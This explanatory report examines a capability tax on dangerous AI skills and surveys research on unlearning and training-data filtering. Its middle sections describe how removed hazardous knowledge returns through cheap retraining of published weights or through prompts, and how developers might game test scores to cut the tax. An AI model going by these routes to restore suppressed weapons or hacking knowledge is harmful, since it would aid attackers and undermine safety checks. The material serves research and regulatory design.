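The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, or notches. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) counted the taxed models closest to a notch between 1991 and 2009. They found 150 just on the lower-tax side and 99 just on the higher-tax side, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Light trucks, which are exempt, didn't bunch on the lower-tax side. Cars with higher sales bunched more, as one would expect if redesigning a car has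 a fixed cost.

Carmakers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with slipperier lubricants or small changes to a car's shape. Some cars also force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe carmakers install this feature to reduce the tax, and drivers can buy kits that claim to disable it. Disabling it would be a mechanical form of restoration. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that these small adjustments around the notches made society worse off overall.

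For an AI developer, the incentive could be much larger. If a $20 million tax started at a score of 50%, a developer at 51% would spend up to $20 million to reach 49%, though this would hardly change what an attacker could do. A developer at 80% might make no effort. A tax that rose smoothly with the score would give both developers a reason to lower their scores, and no reason to stop at 49%.

Even so, Sallee and Slemrod acknowledge that steps may be simpler to administer and easier for people to notice. A step could also suit a skill whose danger jumps at a certain point, as when a model that could complete most stages of an attack becomes able to carry out the whole attack unaided. The regulator would have to place the step at that point, and the test would have to be precise enough to find it.

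Developers may also redesign products to escape the legal definition of what is taxed. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers began selling panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats. An AI company might sell its model without the hacking skill and offer the skill as a separate add-on that the law does not count as part of the model.

### Whether later developers add less risk

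Risks from AI developers may not add up the way damage from motorists does, where a thousand drivers do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one. Sammet and Wale wrote a proposal for an AI governance hackathon to tax training according to a model's size and the data used. In a comment on the proposal, a reader argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates a significant risk, and that each company that catches up adds somewhat less.

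In society's rule, s is therefore close to zero for the first developer, because attackers can't get the skill elsewhere, and rises as rivals acquire it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly judges that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It cautions that comparing a model with existing capabilities at release doesn't settle how much harm the model may do later.

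Each additional supplier of a dangerous skill still widens access to it. Suppose any one supplier's safeguards fail against a particular attacker 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one supplier, the attacker has a 20% chance of getting the skill. With two, the chance is 36%, and with five it is 67%. The first supplier adds the most, but the fifth still adds 8 percentage points. Later suppliers would add less if the same trick worked on every model. But if the second supplier offered its model for download, with safeguards that users could remove, the attacker's chance would rise from 20% to nearly 100%, a far larger increase than the first supplier caused.

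Judging each model only against its rivals can also hide a rise in total risk. Each release may look acceptable next to the last one while the overall risk keeps growing, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares to boiling a frog. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small additions could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if companies may also compare their models with those they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

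Some company policies already include a comparison of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that reserves its critical category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a strict reading, two companies that released equally dangerous models could each say that its own was not unique.

The reader who commented on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested a levy that rose with a model's size relative to the state of the art. If a capability tax worked the same way, a developer's bill would fall whenever a rival moved ahead, even if the developer's own model hadn't changed. This makes sense if the older model has become less dangerous, as a hacking model may once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, but it makes less sense if the model can help someone produce a pathogen that still has no vaccine. A basic charge for the skill,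 with a surcharge for the first developer to reach it, would account for both cases. The surcharge would also encourage companies to wait for someone else to go first, which could slow the spread of dangerous skills but would delay their defensive uses.

The reader ultimately preferred a system of international permission to a tax. Taxes are most useful for guiding the decisions of millions of separate polluters, but the reader doubted that more than 20 companies could meaningfully advance AI.

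### Charging for actual harm instead

Instead of taxing models that show dangerous capabilities, a government could make developers pay after their models cause harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who used to campaign for carbon taxes, compares the two approaches in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He thinks AI differs from carbon in two ways. Two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. An injury caused by AI can also usually be traced to a particular system, whereas nobody can trace a climate injury to one emitter.

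Liability also leaves the choice of precaution to the developer. Return to the example in which removal would cost the developer $7 million, including lost profit. Suppose it could instead vet its customers for $10 million and prevent 80% of the $100 million in harm. Under a tax on the model, vetting wouldn't reduce the bill, so the developer would remove the skill. If the developer had to pay for all harm done with its model, including harm after restoration, the comparison would be:

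| Precaution | Damages avoided | Cost to developer | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill | $75m | $7m | $68m |
| Vet customers | $80m | $10m | $70m |

The developer would choose vetting. If 60% of the attackers it turned away moved to other models, society would gain $22 million from vetting, compared with a $15 million loss from removal. This assumes that genuine defenders pass the vetting easily. Under liability, however, a developer avoids paying for attacks that move to a rival's model, even though the victims are no better off.

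When a person misuses a model, the harm may also be harder to trace than Weil suggests. The victim of a break-in may never find out who did it, let alone which model helped. Liability works better when an AI system run by a known company does the damage itself.

The greatest weakness of liability is that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but a company worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $200 million, or 4% of the expected harm. Insurance doesn't close the gap. According to Weil, current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Liability also can't cover human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

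Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm the plaintiff suffered. When a system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add a charge for the larger risk. One of Weil's examples combines a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people with a one in a million chance of human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per life. The second amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or $80 billion. If a court imposed the whole charge in a single lawsuit, the punitive damages would themselves far exceed what insurers cover.

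US law would have to change as well, because courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a model did no harm until someone used it to start a pandemic, courts would have had no earlier case in which to charge for the risk.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A regulator would decide how much cover a model needed, and the developer could release the model only if an insurer agreed to provide that cover at an affordable price. This would help when a developer was more optimistic than the regulator, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. The premium would work much like a capability tax, but an insurer could lower it for a developer that guarded a dangerous skill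 well. The government would still have to act before release to address harms beyond what any insurer would cover.

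## Experiments on unlearning dangerous knowledge in finished models

A developer that has already trained a model can lower its capability tax by unlearning, which means training the model further until it no longer shows a particular skill or body of knowledge. In experiments, unlearning has reduced scores on tests of dangerous knowledge almost to the level of guessing. But the common methods also damage legitimate knowledge of the same subjects, and modest retraining restores most of what the model seemed to have lost. Some newer methods withstand retraining better, though researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

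### The WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so they asked about closely related knowledge instead. For instance, a question might cover general methods for reconstructing viruses, but not instructions for making smallpox.

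Li and colleagues also designed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, known as activations, which represent what the model has made of the text so far. RMU retrains a few of the layers with two objectives:

L<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖a<sub>new</sub> − c·u‖² over hazardous text

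L<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖a<sub>new</sub> − a<sub>old</sub>‖² over ordinary text

Here a<sub>old</sub> and a<sub>new</sub> are the activations before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far training pushes the activations along u. Training minimizes L<sub>forget</sub> + αL<sub>retain</sub>. The forget objective drives the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers can't use. The retain objective keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and a larger α gives it more weight.

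The hazardous text came from biology papers and from passages about hacking in public code repositories, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU changed only three layers and took no more than 500 training steps. Li and colleagues tried it on three downloadable models, with these results (in per cent correct, where guessing gives 25%):

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
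| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The last four rows come from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge in dozens of subjects.

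### The damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning lowered the general-knowledge score by only one or two points, but it did much more damage in legitimate subjects close to the hazard. Two of the three models scored no better than guessing in introductory virology afterwards. In ordinary computer security, Yi-34B's margin over guessing fell from 59 points to 21, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Scores in college biology, which is further from the hazard, fell much less. A regulator that checked for side effects using an average over dozens of subjects would miss most of this damage.

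Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain objective, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because text on similar subjects tended to reteach the model the hazardous knowledge. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The pattern persists in newer tests. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on several models, using hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and Wikipedia. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on the related harmless text, but didn't change on Wikipedia. A variant of RMU altered the model's response to the related harmless text at least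 as much as its response to the hazardous text.

Researchers have made some progress on the trade-off. A method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowered hazard scores on two models more than RMU did and kept slightly more general knowledge. Both models still did worse on general knowledge than before unlearning.

Some loss of harmless knowledge may be unavoidable, even with better unlearning methods. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a capable model can rebuild a dangerous skill from harmless knowledge, for example by working out how to exploit a program from basic programming concepts. A developer could prevent this only by removing the harmless knowledge too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry. Removing everything a model knows about the subject,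 in order to rule out dangerous uses, would probably remove too much.

Barez and colleagues add that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. If that model writes software, unlearning could also harm the software's users. This is a hypothetical argument, not a measured result, but it suggests that the harm extends beyond security specialists.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

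Li and colleagues checked in several ways whether RMU had only hidden the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but still had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. However, when they retrained an unlearned model on the hacking texts, its score on hazardous computer security recovered.

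That last result is ambiguous, because retraining on those texts might have taught the model the material again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model improved on the 157 test facts, it must have retained them through the unlearning.

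The experiment applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B, using facts from history, general knowledge and WMDP. After at most six passes through the 628 facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached with the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a model that had forgotten everything would still guess 25% correctly and appear to have recovered 36% of the original's accuracy. A model that reached 88% of the original's accuracy would score about 62%, and its margin over guessing would still be about four-fifths of the original's.

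The results differed for facts that Deeb and Roger had planted themselves. They taught the model random birthdays shortly before making it unlearn them, and for two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Tests on planted facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the main training run, where models usually acquire dangerous knowledge.

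A model can also behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When both were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster, a difference that testing the models' answers beforehand could not have revealed.

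According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), customising a model for a harmless, unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning, so the removed knowledge may return even without an attacker.

### More durable methods and their costs

In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a blank model to copy the English-only model, and the copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It suggests a way to make unlearning last: the developer first suppresses the skill in the original model, then distils the result into a fresh one. The fresh model learns the behaviour but not the knowledge that remains hidden in the original.

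Training a fresh model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that takes less. They partly scrambled the suppressed model's internal settings with random noise, then repaired it by distillation. More scrambling made the removal more durable but required more repair. With the most scrambling, the result resisted retraining as well as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted material, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train such a model from scratch. If a full training run cost $100 million in computing, durable removal would therefore cost $60 million to $80 million.

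These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as removing Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training. Removal became more durable, but the general-knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues expect developers with more computing power and the original training data to do better.

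The extra cost is small for a developer that was going to distil anyway, as many do to make a cheaper version of a large model. But the large model still has the skill, so a tax on every model a developer holds would apply to it.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found that older unlearning methods mostly alter the parts of a model that represent broad ideas such as "virus" and "outbreak", which hazardous and harmless texts share. Retraining mostly changes the same parts. This would explain why the older methods damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects and why retraining easily restores the hazardous knowledge. The paper's own method does much less damage because it avoids the shared parts and alters those specific to the hazardous material.

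They tested it on three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and stopped each method once it had disturbed the model's handling of Wikipedia text by a fixed small amount. They then retrained each model for ten passes on related hazardous material and recorded the highest probability it gave to correct answers on separate questions. The new method lowered this probability, relative to the original model, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did. General knowledge scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original, and each run took 5 to 20 minutes.

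This is the most encouraging result so far, because making the unlearning durable lowered the average general-knowledge score so little. However, a ratio of 40 is easier to reach when the older method achieved almost nothing, and a general-knowledge average can hide losses in virology, as it did with RMU. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports strong resistance to relearning hazardous biology on Zephyr-7B, where a standard method failed badly.

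*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing whether safeguards survive changes to a model, cites earlier work in which the best defences lasted only several hundred retraining steps when other researchers tried to break them. Designers had often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

### Why a multiple-choice score is a weak measure of hazard

Li and colleagues present WMDP as a proxy. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. They have some evidence that the proxy is reasonable. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B was about as accurate on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

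Some of the public questions aren't hazardous, however. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of the computer security questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command compresses a file. It estimates that a model that had forgotten only the dangerous material would still score about 30%. A tax on the score would reward a developer for lowering it from 30% to 25%, even though those five points would represent useful knowledge.

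The questions also don't match the texts researchers use for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one for only 46% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A developer that removed exactly what the texts contain might therefore leave much of the tested knowledge in place. A method that sharply lowers the score probably removes much more than the texts contain.

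Hacking is also more a skill than a collection of facts. Choosing the right answer from four options is very different from breaking into a network, which can take dozens of steps. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that researchers had mostly judged the removal of capabilities by multiple-choice questions and had rarely asked for open answers. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in AI agents, similarly criticizes methods that judge what a model still knows by its answers to a set of questions. Developers would find it harder to lower a tax based on practical hacking tests, like those of the UK's AI Security Institute, by suppressing facts, but the unlearning results on WMDP would then be little evidence of how far they could lower it.

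### Published weights and company services

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or retrain the model. When a company keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, an attacker can usually only send prompts. If the company lets customers retrain the model, it can repeat the unlearning before they use the retrained model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation and state that it doesn't protect published weights.

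For a company service, suppressing knowledge without deleting it can still be useful, because an attacker who gets past the model's refusals finds that it can't answer. But the protection is incomplete. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people recovered hazardous information from an RMU model using only hand-written prompts, and Sondej and colleagues report that a few examples in a prompt can restore knowledge that older methods removed.

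Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't take them back, and restoring the removed knowledge is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one attacker needs to retrain the model, since that person can share the restored version with everyone else.

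The share of harm that restoration brings back can determine whether removal is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a model with $100 million of expected harm, suppose a fifth of the harm would move to other models and removal costs $45 million in lost uses and engineering. If restoration brings back 5% of the remaining harm, as it might for a well-guarded service, removal prevents $76 million of harm and society gains $31 million. If restoration brings back 90%, as it might for published weights, removal prevents only $8 million and society loses $37 million. These percentages are illustrative, since no experiment has measured how many attackers would use a restored model.

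### What a tax authority should test

Suppose a tax charged $1 million for every point a model scored above chance on a test of hazardous biology. Yi-34B would owe about $50 million before RMU and about $6 million after it. The developer would save about $44 million with a few hundred training steps, whether it kept the weights or published them. Durable removal by distillation might cost far more and would not reduce the tax any further. A tax that fell as soon as the score did would therefore favour the cheapest way to lower the score, even if it were easy to reverse.

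A better tax base for published models would be the score after retraining. If retraining brought Yi-34B back to 70%, the bill would be $45 million. Some of that score might come from the retraining itself, so the authority would need to give the same retraining to a model that had never seen the hazardous material. If that model reached 35%, the authority could deduct $10 million. For a large commercial model, such a comparison model rarely exists, and training one could cost as much as training the original. Deeb and Roger avoid this expense by testing facts that the retraining can't teach, but they acknowledge that their design doesn't suit skills such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

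Testers would also have to try hard to restore the skill. Lee and colleagues used seven kinds of retraining on WMDP and judged each unlearning method by its result against the most successful one. An authority could set the required effort as a budget in dollars, since a number of training steps doesn't show what an attacker could afford. People other than the developer should do the testing, because earlier defences have failed under outside testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states, and for tests to cover retraining and other alterations, such as compressing the model or merging it with another. Few developers do anything like this now. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading downloadable model whose developer has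 reported retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release.

For a model available only as a service, the authority could use a lighter test. It would need to confirm that the company serves the version the testers examined, and to test it with prompts and with any retraining the company offers customers. The weights could still be stolen, so a company with poor security should face the test for published models.

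In either case, the test should use private questions, include open-ended questions and practical tasks, and cover the neighbouring subjects separately. A developer might receive the full tax reduction only if its model keeps most of its original score in virology and defensive security. The authority should repeat these checks whenever it adds a skill to the taxed list, because Barez and colleagues warn that successive rounds of unlearning can each degrade a model further.

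Measurements inside a model could help identify which models need closer testing. Ataee and Triantafillou found that three of their 12 methods hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B, which would be a good reason to doubt a developer's claim to have deleted something. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a measure of how accessible supposedly forgotten knowledge remained inside a model partly predicted its recovery. The correlation was 0.35 with the amount recovered and −0.70 with the number of retraining steps needed. The measure is therefore useful for screening models, but it can't certify that any particular fact is gone.

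A model that passed every test might still contain the knowledge, and a better method of restoring it could appear later. The authority could reserve the right to reclaim the tax reduction if that happened. But reclaiming the money wouldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, so a model would need the full test before its weights were published.

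## Experiments on leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also lower its capability tax by withholding dangerous material from training. The usual method is data filtering, which removes hazardous passages from the data before training starts. In experiments, filtered models have lacked much of the targeted knowledge but lost little general ability. In most of them, the knowledge has been harder to restore through retraining than in models that underwent unlearning, but anyone with the right data can still restore it easily.

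### How filtering works

A language model learns most of its facts by predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A developer can filter that text by document, scoring every web page or paper for hazardous content and dropping those above a threshold. Token filtering instead hides only the hazardous parts of a document. If the aim is to remove medical knowledge and a travel article has two sentences on treating malaria, a document filter must delete the whole article or let the two sentences through, while a token filter can hide those sentences and keep the rest.

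Unlearning often leaves the suppressed knowledge in the model, where retraining can restore it. If dangerous material is instead filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, apart from whatever the filter missed. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) therefore treats control over training data, control over a model's weights, and guardrails on the deployed system as separate layers of protection.

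The drawback of filtering is that it must be done before a model is trained. If a government added a skill to the taxed list after a model was finished, the developer would have to pay for a new training run or wait to filter its next model.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for hazardous biology. The filter had two stages:

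1. **Keywords.** A language model picked out technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training set.
2. **Classifier.** A smaller language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the remaining 8% and rejected those it rated as probably hazardous.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords flagged.

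O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark used in the unlearning experiments. They had to repair it first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The results, in per cent correct, were:

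| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Guessing gives a score of about 25% on the hazardous questions, so the stricter filter removed roughly two-thirds of the model's margin over guessing, averaged across the two formats. It lowered the average score on general tests by about half a point. The gentler filter raised that average, but mostly because of one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the gain may be due to chance.

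These averages don't show what a virologist would lose. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology separately, with high-school and college questions, but left out virology because it overlaps so much with the hazardous questions. Much of the dual-use penalty would fall in that overlap. RMU had reduced two of three models to guessing in virology, and we can't tell from this experiment whether filtering does better.

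Filtering is cheap if the developer plans for it. The two-stage filter added 0.83% to training compute, which would be $830,000 on a $100 million training run, compared with $60 million to $80 million for the most durable form of unlearning by distillation.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text, which resembles what an ordinary customer might do, didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the others.

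Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise. A tax authority that set a dollar budget for restoration tests would therefore have to decide whether to count the cost of the data.

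A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

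This weakness matters more for models that can search the web, though a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that defenders could benefit, because a company could give its model access to a database of dual-use knowledge when it serves trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the original margin over guessing. At that setting, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly hurt performance in chemistry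 and biology. They didn't test whether retraining would restore the hazardous knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters suggests that regulators shouldn't certify a filter by testing it on sample documents. The classifier that did best on such samples took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

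Some companies already filter their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data used to train its downloadable model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. A tax authority could hardly rely on a company's claim that it had filtered, and would still have to test the finished model.

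### Filtering individual tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used the internal features of a larger model to label tokens as medical or not, then trained a small classifier to label the whole training text. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced each medical token with a blank.

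The researchers expressed the loss of medical skill as a slowdown in training, meaning how many times less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with the stricter token filter and about 30 times with a document filter. Prediction error falls slowly as computing increases, so these ratios are easier to grasp as model sizes. If model size and training text grow in proportion, the token filter left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model of 20 million parameters, while the document filter left it about as good as one of 330 million.

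Token filtering and document filtering both worked better on larger models. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering preserved more skill in biology than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The model with blanked tokens needed 13 times as much retraining text as a model treated with RMU to regain the medical performance of an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. This advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two experiments used different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards. How well filtering withstands retraining may depend heavily on how thorough the filter is.

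Removing all the dangerous material is hard. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more, but the model then gets worse at everything else. They also warn that although filtering has worked better on larger models so far, this trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

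The separation of medicine from biology is encouraging, but separating weapons-related virology from vaccine-related virology will probably be harder. Much of medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas vaccine researchers and weapon makers can use the same papers. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument and say it is hard to get right for dual-use information. They suggest that a developer offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by teaching the missing material to a copy of the filtered one, without training a second model from scratch.

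### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Another way to supply both versions is to train one model and store its dual-use knowledge in parts the developer can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this with virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After the researchers deleted the virology part and retrained the model on virology text, its prediction error remained 0.182 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an improved method to remove biology knowledge and compared it with filtering. For any given loss in harmless subjects, including those close to biology, the new method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did.

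The most developed version is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which the research company AE Studio designed with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

1. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each dual-use subject.
2. When the training text is ordinary, the core learns from it as usual. Now and then, a random module is active too, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
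3. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from only some of it (half, in the main experiment).
4. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module, and most of the specialist knowledge goes with it.

The main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that four modules give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run. Producing all 16 by filtering the training data would take 16 runs, which at $100 million each would cost $1.6 billion instead of roughly $100 million.

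Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters. At 800 million parameters, it roughly matched separately filtered models on ordinary text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. The gap between having a subject and lacking it grew with model size. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When only half the training text had subject labels, a filtered model predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, while GRAM matched one that had completed 60%. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

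Light retraining restored about as little of the removed knowledge as it did after filtering, whereas it restored most of the knowledge after unlearning. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more data should be able to recover some of the knowledge.

Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any of its commercial models and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Anthropic and Roland et al. both warn that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

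With GRAM, the developer still holds the complete model, which a spy could steal. Under a tax on the model, GRAM would therefore save the developer nothing unless the developer destroyed the modules. Under a tax on the service, the developer would owe nothing for a public version without the modules, and the government could decide separately how to treat a complete version for vetted laboratories.

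### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of ordinary language. It can predict how a mutation will affect an organism and generate new DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, developed it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, using about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life. NVIDIA lists versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Anyone can download it.

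Its makers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals and plants. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), they didn't want a public model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

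*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the omission, as intended, weakened the model's grasp of human viral sequences and its predictions about them. According to ScienceBlog, the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving eukaryotic viruses, and its results were "effectively random" when testers tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses.

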